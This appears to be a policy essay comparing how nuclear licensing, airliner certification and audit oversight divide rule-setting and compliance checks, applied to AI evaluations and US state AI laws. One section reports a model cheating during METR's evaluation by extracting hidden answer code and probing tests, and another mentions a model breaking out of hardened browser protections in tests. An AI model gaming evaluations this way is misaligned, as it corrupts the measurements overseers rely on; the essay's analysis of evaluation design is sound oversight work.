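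The case for letting technical committees choose test methods is stronger than the case for letting them set the acceptable level of harm. Public bodies have set such levels before. In 1978, US federal agencies published guidelines on discriminatory hiring tests. The guidelines treat a group's pass rate as a warning sign if it is below four-fifths of the rate for the most successful group. If 50 percent of men and 35 percent of women pass, the ratio is 70 percent and the employer should expect questions. The four-fifths figure is crude, and the agencies wrote the guidelines for paper tests, but officials whom Congress could summon chose the figure, and employers knew it in advance.

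Having government write the criteria can also cause problems. A Canadian AI bill of 2022 left its main definitions to later government regulations, and critics complained that they could not judge a law whose content did not yet exist. Just Security attributes the bill's failure to this, although the bill formally died, along with many others, when Parliament was suspended in January 2025.

A standard can also avoid setting an error rate by requiring each developer to choose a suitable one and document its reasons. The developer's figure would then become the criterion unless a regulator or court rejected it. Buscemi and colleagues expect much of the assessment to rest on expert judgement anyway, and they suggest recording how assessors chose their thresholds so that later standards can draw on the record. Article 41 of the AI Act allows the Commission to write its own specifications, and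 the grounds for doing so include that the standards do not sufficiently address fundamental rights.

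## How do nuclear power, aviation and company accounts divide the work?

European committees are still drafting the standards for high-risk AI, so there is little experience yet of how their criteria work in practice. Nuclear power, aviation and company accounting have decades of such experience. In the United States, these fields differ most in who judges compliance. The regulator's staff judge reactors, the manufacturer's own employees often judge airliners, and a private firm judges a company's accounts.

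| Step | New reactor | New airliner | Listed company's accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criterion | Regulator, in the plant's licence | Regulator, in general rules | A private standards board that the regulator recognises |
| Test method | Partly in the licence, with details from the company | Company proposes, regulator or its delegates accept | A separate board's auditing rules, with samples chosen by the auditor |
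| Finding | Company, with spot checks by inspectors | Company | Company prepares the figures, auditor tests them |
| Compliance judgement | Regulator's staff | Regulator, or company employees acting for it | Private audit firm |
| Consequence | Permission to load fuel | Permission to sell the design | Regulator can reject the accounts or sue |

### A plate above a screen

American reactors used to need one licence for construction and another for operation, so a finished plant could stand idle while its owner waited for the second. A combined licence covers both. It must list the inspections, tests and analyses the company will perform and the acceptance criteria that are "necessary and sufficient" to show that the plant matches its licence. The industry calls these entries ITAAC. In February 2012, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) issued a combined licence with 875 entries for Unit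 3 of the Vogtle plant in Georgia. According to the NRC's *10 CFR 52.103(g) Basis Document*, 819 came from the standard AP1000 reactor design and 56 were specific to the site.

Entry 192 concerns a plate meant to keep flakes of paint from clogging screens in a reactor building. If the reactor loses its cooling water, the water that collects inside the building has to flow back to the core through these screens. The plate juts out above them so that flakes land far enough away to sink before reaching the screens.

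In August 2016 the operator, Southern Nuclear, asked to relax two of the plate's three dimensions. NRC's *Safety Evaluation by the Office of New Reactors* explains why the staff agreed. Southern had recalculated how far flakes would drift, using the slowest settling rate from tests of similar coatings. It also assumed that flakes travel 1.4 times further than that rate implies. In this calculation, no flakes reached the screens. The staff audited the calculation, and NRC (2017) announced the amendment in the government's official gazette.

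| Dimension of the plate | Original criterion | Amended criterion | As built |
|---|---|---|---|
| Height above the screens | At most 1 ft | At most 1 ft 3 in | 1 ft 1 in |
| Reach in front | At least 10 ft | At least 8 ft 3 in | 8 ft 7.6 in |
| Reach to the side | At least 7 ft | At least 7 ft | 7 ft 0.3 in |

The last column comes from Yox (2021), *ITAAC Closure Notification on Completion of ITAAC 2.2.03.08c.vii*, the letter in which Southern told the NRC that it had met the criterion. The plate would have failed the original criterion on two of its three dimensions and passed on the other by less than a third of an inch.

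Southern asked for the criterion to be changed five years before it claimed compliance, and it had to show staff, who could refuse the request, that the plate would still serve its purpose. These facts make it much less suspicious that Southern then built something that would have failed the old criterion.

### From 398 letters to one finding

Southern sent the NRC a letter like this for every criterion. Staff checked that each letter quoted the licence word for word and gave enough information to support its conclusion, but this review did not establish that the company had done the work. The NRC relied on inspectors to check that, and they targeted about 37 percent of the criteria. They recorded 121 deficiencies at Unit 3, 64 of which affected a criterion. The NRC rated all 64 as having very low safety significance. The two most serious deficiencies fell outside the criteria, so inspectors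 who looked only at the list might have missed them. In one, Southern had failed to notice that workers were running safety cables too close to other cables and installing faulty earthquake supports. In the other, it had not kept the required one-inch gap between cables inside some electrical cabinets.

On 29 July 2022 Southern declared that it had met all the criteria, which by then numbered 398. The law gives the final decision to the Commission, but the commissioners had delegated it to their staff in 2013. Andrea Veil, who ran the office of reactor regulation, signed NRC's *Finding That the Acceptance Criteria in the Combined License Are Met* (2022), which took effect on 3 August. The staff could finish in five days because they had been approving criteria one at a time for years. Those approvals were provisional, and staff could withdraw one if new information cast doubt on it (NRC,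 2022).

### The price of fixing criteria in advance

The NRC could write these criteria before construction because it had already certified the design, and because most of them describe things that engineers can measure. One required two fire hoses to each deliver at least 75 gallons a minute from a tank high in the building. Yox (2022), in *ITAAC Closure Notification on Completion of 2.3.04.04.ii*, reported 82 and 95. Southern had tested with the tank above its minimum permitted level, which makes passing easier. But the permitted levels span only 1.1 feet, and the tank sits 187 feet above the hoses, so the extra water could have added only a fraction of a gallon a minute. Anyone with Yox's letter and some school physics can confirm that the water level did not decide the result, unlike the choice of test method in Flint.

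Even so, the wording of the criteria caused problems, because they are legal requirements that a company must satisfy as written (Nist and Lopez-Santiago, 2024, *10 CFR Part 52 Construction Lessons-Learned Report*). One batch of coating had a density of 99.88 pounds per cubic foot when the minimum was 100, so Southern had to write an analysis to justify using it and the NRC had to review that analysis. A flow test specified nitrogen, so Southern needed a licence amendment to use compressed air, even though air was technically acceptable. Another criterion required the company to inspect certain cable sheaths in their final position before loading fuel, although workers could install them only after the fuel was in.

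Southern and NRC staff also disagreed about what some criteria meant. Several tests had to take place at "pre-operational" pressure, temperature and flow, which the licence never defined. Southern thought a criterion on access control required it only to inspect the layout of the barriers. NRC staff thought it also had to show that the barriers worked, and Southern eventually ran the tests. Weekly public meetings helped settle such arguments, and staff agreed to review in advance Southern's plans for meeting each criterion. But some plans were too vague to reveal a disagreement, which then emerged only when inspectors arrived.

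By August 2023 the NRC had processed 195 requests to amend the licences of Vogtle's two new reactors. The average review took 164 days in 2013 and 250 in 2016. Managers then set deadlines, and staff later processed two simple requests in 46 and 63 days. Delay is expensive because the owners of an unfinished plant pay interest on billions of dollars while it earns nothing, as the Breakthrough Institute's *What the Nuclear Regulatory Commission Got Right at Vogtle 3* points out. The count of 195 overstates the trouble, though, because some requests only merged or deleted overlapping criteria to save paperwork. Nist and Lopez-Santiago conclude that the NRC caused no unnecessary delay. This is the agency's assessment of its own work, but the NRC did approve most requests by the date Southern asked for.

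The Nuclear Energy Institute (2022), which represents the industry, wants criteria only for the parts that matter most to safety. It also wants companies to be able to build a changed design at their own risk while the NRC considers the change, since a plant without fuel cannot expose anyone to radiation. The second proposal seems reasonable for reactors, because the danger starts at a clear point, when fuel is loaded.

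### Boeing employees acting for the FAA

The FAA, the aviation regulator, has too few engineers to check every requirement an airliner must meet, so Congress lets it authorise a manufacturer's employees to determine on its behalf whether the aircraft meets them. When Boeing developed the 737 MAX, roughly 1,500 of its employees had this role, and an FAA office of a few dozen people supervised them.

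The Boeing 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which tended to push the nose up in some manoeuvres. Boeing added software called MCAS that moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down again. False readings from a single sensor on each plane triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, and 346 people died.

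FAA rules require more severe failures to be rarer. Official guidance limits catastrophic failures to about one in a billion flight hours and does not allow any single fault to cause one. These criteria are precise, but which of them applies depends on someone's judgement of how bad a failure would be. Boeing classed an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major", two levels below "catastrophic", which made a rate of one in 100,000 flight hours acceptable. Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and respond within about four seconds.

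The NTSB (2019) examined that assumption in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*. Boeing's simulator tests had reproduced the tail movement MCAS would cause, but not the false sensor reading that triggered it. On the real flights, that reading also set off a stall warning and alerts about speed and altitude, so the pilots had to work out what was wrong while several alarms were going off.

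### What the FAA did not know

Boeing first designed MCAS for rare high-speed manoeuvres, with a limit of 0.6 degrees of tail movement. In 2016 it extended the software to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. The Transportation Department's inspector general (2020) reported that FAA flight-test staff knew about the change, but key certification engineers and the officials who decided how much training pilots needed said they did not. The training officials had agreed that the training requirements need not mention MCAS.

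Boeing had presented the MCAS software as a modification of an existing system, so FAA engineers paid it little attention. By late 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the plane's 87 certification plans to Boeing's authorised employees, and this work included the safety assessment that covered MCAS.

*The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, 2020) reports that in 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator and judged the result "catastrophic". The committee found no sign that Boeing told the FAA. Notes of a 2013 meeting record a recommendation to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to the old system, because calling it new might lead to more certification work and pilot training. A Boeing employee authorised to act for the FAA agreed with that plan. In a 2016 survey of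 such employees, 39 percent of respondents reported undue pressure.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review (2019), a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign regulators, thought a regulator could safely let manufacturers such as Boeing judge much of their own work if it stayed closely involved. On the 737 MAX, the panel found, the FAA knew too little about MCAS, an automated flight-control function, to judge whether Boeing's plan for assessing it was adequate.

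Events after the first crash support that view. In December 2018, FAA analysts estimated that the MAX could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed the software. The agency itself, not a delegate, decided to let the planes keep flying and rely on a notice to pilots while Boeing worked on a fix.

### The 2020 reform

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. Manufacturers now have to tell the FAA about any system that can act on the controls without a pilot's command, and how it might fail. The FAA must approve each manufacturer's employee who acts on its behalf and assign them an FAA adviser. Supervisors who interfere with these employees can be fined. Before the FAA delegates the safety assessment of a critical design feature, it also has to check the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will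 behave, such as Boeing's assumption that 737 MAX pilots would respond to a malfunction within four seconds.

Results have been mixed. A group of experts that the Act created reported in 2024 that Boeing had reorganised its authorised unit in a way that made retaliation harder but still possible. A month earlier, a panel had blown off a nearly new MAX in flight because workers had not put back four bolts. The fault was in how that plane was built, not in the design, and the FAA responded by capping Boeing's production.

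In 2019 the FAA took over issuing the certificate that each new MAX needs before delivery, and in 2022 it did the same for the 787. In September 2025 it returned part of this work to Boeing, with the two issuing certificates in alternate weeks. It had already renewed Boeing's wider authority to make findings, for three years from June 2025. Congress kept delegation but changed what the company has to disclose.

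### Who checks a company's accounts

Listed American companies prepare their own accounts under rules from the Financial Accounting Standards Board, a private body that the SEC recognises. A private audit firm then gives an opinion on the accounts. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) writes the rules on how to audit, subject to the SEC's approval, and inspects the firms. Congress created the PCAOB in 2002 after the frauds at Enron and WorldCom. Until then the profession had written its own auditing rules, and firms had reviewed each other.

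Suppose a manufacturer records $4 million of sales on 31 December. Under the accounting rules, a sale counts when the customer gains control of the goods. The auditing rules require enough evidence, so the auditor compares contracts with shipping records and finds that the goods left in January. The error matters if it means the accounts are no longer fair "in all material respects". If the year's profit is $100 million, even an error of the full $4 million is below the 5 percent of profit that auditors often use as a rule of thumb. But SEC staff warned in 1999 that an error below that threshold can still be material, for instance if it hides a failure to meet analysts' forecasts.

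The auditor writes neither set of rules but still has to decide what "material" means for the company, which also pays for the audit. Someone else examines the auditor's work afterwards to limit this discretion.

PCAOB inspectors read a sample of audit files to check how the firm reached its opinion. They do not re-audit the company, much as Michigan's Auditor General examined the drinking-water office and not the water. The Board found that 46 percent of the audits it reviewed in its 2023 inspections lacked enough evidence to support the auditor's opinion, compared with 39 percent in 2024. At the four largest American firms, the rate fell from 26 to 20 percent. Inspectors select riskier audits, so the rates for all audits are probably lower, and an opinion based on too little evidence may still be correct. Even so, 20 percent is high for the largest firms after two decades of inspections.

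The sample works only if firms cannot predict it. Between 2015 and 2017, staff at KPMG, one of the four, obtained confidential lists of the audits that the Board planned to inspect, with help from current and former Board employees. They reviewed some of the files again before the inspectors arrived. KPMG paid a $50 million penalty in 2019. Inspectors need to have been auditors to do the job well, so the firms they inspect are also their most likely next employers.

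The PCAOB's position has weakened. In 2010 the Supreme Court struck down the rule that protected its members from dismissal without good cause, so the SEC can replace them at will. In 2025 the House of Representatives voted to abolish the PCAOB and give its work to the SEC, but the Senate's rules on budget bills kept the measure out of the final law. The SEC's new chairman pushed out the PCAOB's head that July, and the SEC named a largely new board in early 2026. The PCAOB continues to inspect audit firms.

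### Why the reactor went better than the airliner

The FAA's limit of one in a billion was decades old when Boeing designed the MAX, so stable criteria do not explain the difference. The two regulators differed in what happened when the product changed. Southern could not shorten a plate by 21 inches without a public amendment and a new calculation. When Boeing more than quadrupled the movement that MCAS could command, the FAA engineers responsible for certifying it did not review it again because they did not know about the change.

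The NRC got information in several ways. Southern had to report anything that undermined an earlier letter, and an on-site inspector read the company's log of problems every day. The FAA depended much more on what Boeing chose to emphasise. PCAOB inspectors can read a firm's whole file, but they usually do so after investors have relied on the opinion.

The NRC also had staff who could follow a calculation about drifting paint and judge whether the margin was big enough. In *Lessons Learned from Part 52 Implementation*, Roberts gives Southern's count of 143,000 hours spent inspecting the two reactors by mid-2022. The reactors were the only nuclear power plants under construction in the country after 2017, and Nist and Lopez-Santiago expect priorities to be harder to set when several different designs are built at once.

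## Why do AI evaluations mix measuring with deciding what the rule means?

An inspector at Vogtle could check the plate above the screens with a tape measure, using a unit everyone agreed on. No comparable instrument exists for measuring "substantial help" with a weapon, so an AI evaluator has to design the measurement first. That means deciding who will use the model, what software will run it and how to treat a doubtful result. Some of these seemingly technical choices settle what the criterion requires.

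### Does the test measure what the rule names?

A written driving test is good evidence that someone knows the road signs, but poor evidence that they can park. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 articles on benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks) for language models, uses the term "construct validity" for the degree to which a score supports a claim about the thing of interest. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, says in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) that questions about pathogens may only reveal a general knowledge of microbiology. It also says that "capture the flag" hacking exercises may reward puzzle-solving more than the skills of a real attacker.

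A relevant test can still reward the wrong thing. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5, its most capable model at the time, reports scores on two long virology tasks. The company treats scores above 0.80 as notable. Mythos 5 scored 0.91 on one task and 0.77 on the other, where an earlier model had scored 0.81. Anthropic attributed the drop to shorter answers, which often skipped small steps that earn points, and did not think the model had become less capable. If a law had set a limit of 0.80 on that task, the newer model would have passed because its answers were shorter.

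By mid-2025, leading language models were beating experts on written biology benchmarks. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the models also helped novices with laboratory work. The researchers gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. Half had only the internet, and the other half also had models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety filters off. The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with models did so, as did five of the 76 without. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

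This suggests that benchmarks overstate how much a model helps a beginner, but the evidence is weak. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. On other measures, the models seemed to help. People who had them succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner, and a larger share of them reached 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. The invented law on biological weapons doesn't define "substantial" help, so an evaluator has to decide whether help means finishing, finishing sooner or getting further.

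### How hard should testers try?

Elicitation means drawing out what a model can do, for example with careful prompts, extra tools and repeated attempts. Participants in the biology trial had four hours of training in using language models, and 40 percent of those with access never uploaded a picture to a model. If a rule is about beginners, the test should arguably include such unskilled use. But Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case, because newer models and better tools could help a beginner more.

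Anthropic made nearly the opposite assumption in an exercise on protecting crops from an engineered fungus. It paired each of six biologists with an expert in using language models. Two of the three teams with general biologists outperformed all three teams with plant-disease specialists. Each team spent 16 hours on its plan, and graders estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. The exercise suggests what a model can do for someone who has skilled help, though six teams is a very small sample and the time saved is only an estimate.

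The right assumption depends on whom the rule is supposed to stop. A statute about "a beginner" doesn't specify whether the beginner has a friend who is good at prompting, so the evaluator decides this by choosing whom to recruit.

Anthropic found that getting the best scientific work out of Mythos 5 took a lot of expertise and often several rounds, and it treated this as a reason to discount impressive test results. A cautious regulator could conclude the opposite, since a determined attacker may put in more work than the testers did. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer conceding in its framework that other actors may do this. The reviewers still gave that developer only 50 percent on elicitation, because it had not shown that its own tests were thorough enough.

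### The software around the model

A language model needs software, called a harness, to pass it information, carry out its actions and control what it remembers. In September 2026, changing the harness raised a score from 62.7 to 99.9 percent.

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results for Astra, OpenAI's new flagship model, under two harnesses. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep, and Astra's best score was 62.7 percent. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. Astra's best score there was 99.9 percent, in a run that used a lower reasoning setting than the best Standard run and cost less ($18,817 against $26,098). With reasoning effort set to "none",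 it still scored 96.7 percent.

OpenAI had complained about the Standard harness in July. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explained that the software discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves once the record grew long, so an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had to work out each game repeatedly. Keeping the reasoning and condensing the history raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 percent. OpenAI argued that evaluators should use the settings in its own products. ARC Prize defends the minimal Standard harness because it treats every developer's model alike, but now reports both scores.

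Each harness measures something worth knowing, but people can easily confuse the results. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* traces a widely repeated comparison, which the news site had itself published, between Astra's 99.9 percent and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7 percent.

ARC-AGI-3 tests puzzle-solving, not safety, but the same choice would arise under a safety law. If the law limits what "a model" can do, someone has to decide whether that means the model in a plain harness or in the best one available. OpenAI's argument for realistic settings is even stronger for dangerous capabilities, because an attacker would use the product as sold, or improve on it. But a developer facing a legal limit would want a low score, unlike OpenAI on the puzzles, and would benefit from a harness that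 made its model forgetful.

### When the model cheats

In June, METR tried to estimate GPT-5.6 Sol's "time horizon", the length of software task, measured by how long it takes a human, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. The model often cheated. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer, and in others it hid code in its draft submissions to reveal the tests it would have to pass. METR (2026) published three estimates.

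| How METR counted cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The top of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work because leaving out the cheating removed all the data for several of the longest tasks. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that, by METR's usual rule, the model was roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. Under a hypothetical legal limit of 24 hours, the model would pass by that rule and fail by either of the others.

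The right way to count cheating depends on the purpose of the limit. If lawmakers worry about models doing research without people, METR's usual rule of scoring cheating as a failure makes sense, because a model that steals the answer hasn't done the research. But if they worry about models escaping restrictions, extracting hidden code is the behaviour they want to catch, and scoring it as a failure makes a model that does it look safer.

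METR did not consider any of the three numbers robust. It still judged that the model was below the "Critical" level for self-improvement in OpenAI's framework, relying on other scores OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. This judgement about compliance may well be right, but it was not based on the measurement METR had set out to make.

### A limit of 1.5

Suppose a law forbids releasing a model that makes a beginner more than 1.5 times as likely to succeed at a laboratory task needed for a biological weapon. So few people finished in the biology trial that Hong and colleagues combined the results of all five tasks afterward, and estimated that the models made success at a "typical" task 1.42 times as likely. Under their statistical assumptions, there was a 95 percent chance that the true ratio lay between 0.74 and 2.62, so the models could have lowered the success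 rate or more than doubled it.

| How the evaluator reads the limit | Figure compared with 1.5 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The best estimate must be below it | 1.42 | Pass |
| The whole interval must be below it | 2.62 | Fail |
| Only an interval wholly above it is a breach | 0.74 | Pass |

All three readings use the same data and statistics. They differ in who bears the risk when the evidence leaves doubt, which lawyers would call a question of burden of proof. Under the second, the developer has to prove that the model is safe enough, and under the third, the regulator has to prove that it is not. The evaluator has to pick a reading because the law doesn't specify one, just as the court in *Teva* had to pick one of three averages because the patent didn't specify which to use.

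The choice also affects how people design trials. If only an interval wholly above 1.5 counts as a breach, a developer benefits from running a small trial, because a small trial gives a wide interval. If the whole interval must be below 1.5, even a useless model will usually fail a small trial. If a trial measures only completion of the three core tasks, where one person in fifteen succeeds without a model, the usual formula shows that it would need about 660 people in each group to give a useless model an even chance of passing. Hong and colleagues had 76 people in one group and 77 in the other.

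More ordinary choices, such as how to count dropouts, can matter too. In the trial, 68.8 percent of people with models succeeded at growing cells, against 55.3 percent without. The probability of a gap at least that large by chance was 5.9 percent, just above the conventional cut-off of 5. That calculation counted dropouts as failures. Among people who attended nearly every session, the gap was slightly wider and the probability was 2.5 percent. If a law banned "statistically significant" help with this task, whether the ban covered these models would therefore depend on how the evaluator treated dropouts.

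Lawmakers, not statisticians, should decide who bears the doubt, just as they should decide the acceptable error rate for benefits software. The choice depends on how much worse it is to release a dangerous model than to hold back a harmless one. Congress made such a choice when it gave veterans the benefit of the doubt, the rule at issue in *Bufkin*. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) proposes basing misuse limits on expected harm, which would include the consequences of error in the calculation. For biology, though, the paper reports that data are scarce and that it still lacks expert estimates of how much a model helps at each stage. For now, a lawmaker who wanted a number would have to choose it without those estimates.

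### Two companies in doubt

Without such a law, developers decide for themselves how to treat doubt about whether a model has reached a given risk level. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached its "Critical" level for cyberattacks. A model is Critical if, without human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws "in many hardened real-world critical systems", or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets given only a broad goal. Because of this doubt alone, OpenAI tightened security and paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the new controls.

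By 1 September OpenAI had firmly concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). In expert-led tests, the model had broken out of a hardened browser's protections and gained full control of a hardened operating system. Whether those results amount to "many" critical systems depends on what "many" means, and more testing would not settle that unless someone first said how many is enough. OpenAI chose the reading that put more duties on itself, then separately judged that its safeguards were good enough for release.

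Read literally, a "cannot rule out" trigger could cover almost any advanced model. According to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), tests were generally not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability. OpenAI evidently required more than a bare possibility, since it had placed GPT-5.6 Sol below Critical, but it did not say how much more in its August announcement.

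In June, Anthropic had resolved its doubt about Mythos 5 the other way, judging that the model did not cross CB-2, its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses that threshold if it can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is now the main barrier to developing such weapons. Anthropic called the judgement "much less clear" than for earlier models, and thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

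The crop exercise was some of the strongest evidence that Mythos 5 had crossed the threshold. Several outside experts also said it did work they would otherwise have asked a specialist consultant to do. But the model rarely produced ideas that reviewers thought were new, and it carried out plans after detecting flaws in them. Anthropic could not check whether the model's biological designs would work in practice. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer makes the final decision in such cases.

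Anthropic's result depended heavily on the wording of CB-2, because a model can help experts a great deal without being able to replace them. *CB Threat Models*, an outside summary, gives a different definition for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview. Under that definition, the model would cross the threshold if it could "significantly help" attackers, such as moderately resourced teams with expert support, make weapons far more destructive than COVID-19. If that summary is accurate, Anthropic's June finding would have put its model much closer to crossing the older threshold, although Anthropic would still have had to judge the scale of the harm.

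Anthropic used the opposite default for its lower threshold, CB-1, which concerns help with known weapons. It said it would treat Mythos 5 as over that line unless it had compelling evidence to the contrary. The difference may be defensible, since Anthropic already had safeguards for CB-1, but it reflects a policy on how to handle doubt, not a test result. In practice, the two companies behaved more alike than one would expect from their labels. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 had not crossed CB-2, but still used filters to restrict advanced biology in the public version. A law that imposed duties only when a model crossed the threshold would not have required those filters. In September, Anthropic placed the model's successor, Mythos 5.1, below CB-2 as well, "with some uncertainty".

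### Should the law define the tests?

Lawmakers have mostly left these questions open. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026) argues that the EU's AI Act makes evaluation a duty "without stabilizing its technical meaning". The Act requires developers of general-purpose models to use standardised protocols that reflect "the state of the art", but gives little guidance on what those are. In the United States, the voluntary risk framework from NIST, the federal standards institute, calls for documented tests and metrics without specifying what would be sufficient. In practice, this shifts the job of defining evaluation onto the companies the law is supposed to control.

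NTIA's *AI System Evaluations* (2024) reports that when a US government agency asked for comments on AI accountability, respondents disagreed about whether independent audits were possible before people had agreed on the criteria. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that the lack of technical standards makes evaluators' results hard to compare.

El Filali and Bedar also note the familiar defence of open wording, that detailed rules soon go out of date. Events in 2026 support it. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, so the benchmark could no longer measure improvement. OpenAI also worried that the model might have seen the answers in training (contamination), and built a replacement from 20 flaws that had become public more recently. A statute that named ExploitBench would have kept requiring the old test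 until the legislature amended it. METR similarly does not consider its tasks reliable for horizons as long as 270 hours. Anthropic had to correct some biology scores for an earlier model because faulty tool calls had slightly distorted them.

But this argument against writing particular benchmarks into law does not apply to every choice an evaluator makes. ExploitBench stopped being useful within months, but a rule on whether cheating counts, or on whether the upper end of an interval must be below the limit, would not become outdated in the same way. A regulator could require evaluators to give the model at least the memory and tools that paying customers get, and to assume an attacker with a stated level of skill. It could leave the choice of tasks to the people who know which ones still work.

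## Who sets criteria and who checks compliance under US state laws and the White House Accord?

The frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois mostly require a developer to write down its own safety rules and follow them. They do not specify how much memory evaluators should give a model during a test or how skilled an attacker they should assume. A second California law lets the state approve outside evaluators, and developers can choose whether to hire them. At the federal level, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement, in September 2026.

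| Instrument | Who writes the criterion | Who chooses the test method | Who judges compliance | Who can penalise | What a favourable judgement is worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Developer, on topics the law lists | Developer | Developer, or a court if the state sues | Attorney General, through a court | Nobody issues one |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Developer, on topics the law lists | Developer | Developer, or a court if the state sues | Attorney General, through a court | Nobody issues one |
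| Illinois SB 315, with audits from 2028 | Developer, on topics the law lists | Developer for the model, auditor for the audit | Auditor whom the developer hires | Attorney General | Reassurance for the state and the public |
| California SB 813, with designation rules due by January 2028 | Evaluator, unless it adopts an existing standard | Evaluator | Evaluator | Nobody, though the state can drop the evaluator | Evidence in a lawsuit over harm |
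| White House Accord, September 2026 | Company | Company and its auditor | Auditor, reporting to a committee of the board | Nobody | Reputation |

### Developers' own rules in California and New York

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a frontier AI framework that describes how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. The legislature defined this roughly as the risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident. It also listed topics the framework must cover, including how the developer sets the thresholds at which a model becomes dangerous. The legislature did not choose any thresholds itself, so developers set their own criteria for meeting the state's goal of reducing catastrophic risk.

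A developer that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue to collect the penalty, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025). But a loose framework is hard to break. Suppose one developer promises never to release a model that makes a beginner more than 1.5 times as likely to succeed at a dangerous laboratory task. A rival promises to release a model only if its safety chief considers the risk acceptable. In trials, each company's new model makes beginners 1.8 times as likely to succeed, and both companies release their models. The first developer has broken its framework, but the rival has followed its own as long as its safety chief considered the risk acceptable.

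This gives developers a reason to promise less. The Attorney General could still act against the rival, because the penalties also cover a framework that fails to meet the statute's requirements, and the rival's arguably contains no threshold. A court would then have to decide how vague a framework can be. Developers can also rewrite their frameworks without anyone's permission, though they have to publish a material change and their reasons within 30 days. Southern Nuclear, by contrast, had to persuade the regulator before it could shorten the plate at Vogtle.

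The state gets most of its facts from the companies. Large developers send California's emergency agency a summary of the risks from models they use internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they propose. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law also protects certain employees who report a violation or a serious danger to the public. An earlier draft would have required large developers to hire an outside auditor every year to check whether they followed their own safety protocols, and to send the results to the Attorney General. *SB 813* (2026), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a later bill, lists this among several audit duties that California legislators proposed but did not enact.

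Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to bring it close to California's law. The version they had passed that June set an open-ended standard by banning developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amended law drops the ban and relies on frameworks that developers write. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee developers. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

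### What an Illinois auditor checks

Illinois adopted a requirement for annual independent audits, which California left out. Its SB 315, which OpenAI and Anthropic both supported, covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and otherwise largely copies California's duties. The auditor may see all material reasonably necessary for the audit. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the auditor must report whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the bill, describe any material deviations and the reasons for them, and assess the company's internal controls in detail. The Attorney General and the state's emergency agency can read the report, and the public can read a high-level summary on the developer's website.

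One of the developer's duties is to follow its own framework, so the auditor largely checks the company against a document the company wrote. The auditor does not have to test a model. For example, if the framework promises a trial with beginners before each release, the auditor can look for records of that trial. If the framework sets no minimum number of participants, the developer can keep its promise with a trial of only ten people, even though a trial that small could reveal almost nothing.

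The audit should still catch a developer that skipped the trial altogether, which in California might come to light only if an employee spoke up. The auditor then decides how much the omission matters. By a simple count, a developer that kept 39 of its 40 promises has substantially complied, but perhaps not if the broken promise was to run the biology trial. Financial auditors face a similar question when they decide whether an error is "material", and they have decades of practice and official guidance to draw on.

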